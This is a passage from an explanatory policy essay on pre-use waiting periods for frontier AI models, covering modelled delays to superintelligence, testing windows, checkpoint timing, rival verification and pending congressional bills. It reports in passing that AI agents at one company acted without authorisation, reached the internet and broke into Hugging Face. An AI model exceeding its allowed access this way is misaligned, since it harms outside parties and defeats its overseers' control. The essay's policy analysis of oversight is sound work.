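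What a company does during the wait matters as much as its length. If nobody tests the model, q is zero and the company finds nothing. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reaches a related result with an economic model in which a company divides its computing power between customers, safety research and making its AI more capable. In one pessimistic case, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if the company goes at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces this to 51% without delaying any new capability. Also cutting capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point under the best such rule Gan tested. These figures depend heavily on the economic model's assumptions, but they are a reason not to treat delay as an end in itself.

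The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* weighs the risk of catastrophe against the lives that advanced AI might save, counting only people who already exist. Under many of its assumptions, the best course is to develop human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom adds that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

### How much a wait slows progress

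Besides giving testers time, the waiting period is meant to slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress to estimate the effect in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). In that model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

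Both delays are longer than a single wait because the company has to wait again for each new model. They are much shorter than all the waits combined because research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

A simplified example shows both effects. Suppose that each new model takes 120 days of research at today's speed, and that each one makes research 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor did. During a wait, staff use the previous model:

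| Model | Finished with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 120 | Day 120 | Day 120 |
| Second | Day 200 | Day 205 | Day 220 |
| Third | Day 253 | Day 263 | Day 293 |
| Fourth | Day 289 | Day 303 | Day 347 |
| Fifth | Day 313 | Day 331 | Day 384 |

Each 14-day wait delays the company by slightly less than five days, because the older model does two-thirds of the work the new one would have done. After four waits, the company is about 19 days behind. With 60-day waits, it is 72 days behind. The longer waits cause slightly less delay in proportion to their length, because the company finishes the fourth model before the third has completed its wait, so the waits begin to overlap.

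The AI Futures Project's own estimates are similar. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay fully automated AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He expects a 14-day wait throughout this period to delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. These are medians of very wide ranges. They also don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's result, because both come from the same group's modelling.

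Lifland's estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. The delay would be shorter if companies had to wait only after major advances. The underlying model also assumes that AI's research judgement improves quickly. In *AI Takeoff*, Ron Bodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI is slower to learn whether a good experimental result has any real value. Slowing that one kind of improvement to a sixth of its assumed rate moved the automation of most white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. The date therefore depends far more on this uncertain assumption than on any waiting period now under discussion.

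Even so, the estimates are useful for comparing policies. In Lifland's model, the six-week pretraining delay sets dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of a company's computing power. They roughly estimate that this would gain a year if it began in January 2027, almost three times the effect of a 60-day wait. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider such a cap about as good as a waiting rule or slightly better, and would ideally use both. The cap slows research immediately, whereas a waiting rule has more effect in the long term.

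In his September essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain an extra year or two. On these estimates, his proposed wait would gain about a third of a year and Anthropic's current one about five weeks. That is a serious shortfall if the main purpose is to slow AI down. It matters less if the purpose is to find flaws before a model influences its successors, since testers get 14 or 60 days with each model however much the waits slow AI overall.

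### Problems that take longer to appear

Some flaws will emerge only after the wait ends. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed behaviour that staff later found by using the model, and two weeks might not have been enough either. Wang expects such misses to become a bigger problem as models become more capable, because flaws involving memory, long tasks or large groups of agents are harder to bring out in a short test. That is one of her reasons for letting X rise over time.

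Testers can make up for some of the missing time by running many copies at once. Catching a one-in-500,000 problem takes 1.5 million outputs, or about 107,000 a day for 14 days, which automated tests could manage. But running copies in parallel can't fit a 30-day project into two weeks. The problem behind the Hugging Face intrusion also developed slowly. Some agents had reached the internet 14 days after the first unauthorised note, and the break-in began 60 days after it. No waiting period would have applied, since OpenAI was still training and testing those models, but two weeks of observation starting from the first note would have ended just as the problem became serious.

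This objection is a better argument for longer waits than for no wait. It is also a reason to lift restrictions gradually. After the first 14 days, a company could let the new model do only research that people can easily repeat, and some weeks later let it write training data or grade a successor's answers.

### When training counts as finished

Anthropic counts its 14 days from the end of training, but training may have no clear end, because companies often train a model further after staff have started using it. If the waiting period starts at an early checkpoint, testers may examine a weaker model than the one researchers eventually get. Restarting the period after every change could add another two weeks for a harmless correction, and a company might put off a correction that would have made the model safer.

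Wang prefers to give every checkpoint its own waiting period. A company that registered a checkpoint each day under a 14-day rule could always use the model from two weeks earlier, but it would have 14 checkpoints under test at any time. Registering one each week would be more practical, with only two under test. She also mentions starting the waiting period at any checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the one that staff will use. This would avoid needless repetition, but someone independent would have to decide what counts as similar, because the homeopathic learning experiments showed that a modest change in training data can greatly change a model's behaviour.

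### Rivals and verification

A company that waits alone gives its competitors a small advantage. If Gould and Bostock are right, a 14-day wait sets the company back 37 days by the time anyone reaches superintelligence, which could decide a very close race. A law would remove this problem between American companies but not between the United States and China.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow down without losing its main advantage, which is having about nine times as much computing power for AI rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the work, computing power increasingly replaces extra researchers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to imitate or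 steal. They also suggest a far stricter rule that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

These arguments make a 60-day wait look tolerable. They are less convincing for a slowdown of many years. Lifland considers such a slowdown necessary and thinks it would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei also wants coordination with China, but regards stopping AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable".

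Rivals also need a way to check that a company is waiting. A hash proves that a checkpoint existed by a certain date, but it can't prove that staff didn't use it during the waiting period or that they registered every checkpoint they used. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could break almost any rule of this kind on unmonitored computers. He proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors verify the reports. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could do some of this checking now, but no comparable arrangement covers the whole industry.

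### Bills before Congress

Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and use, as well as public releases, if they pose an unacceptable risk to the public. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law, but all three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

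The bills cover different steps. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, a step where companies' own checks are already most thorough. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a rule on research use. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could presumably include a waiting period. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028, a year after the AI Futures Project's median date for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.
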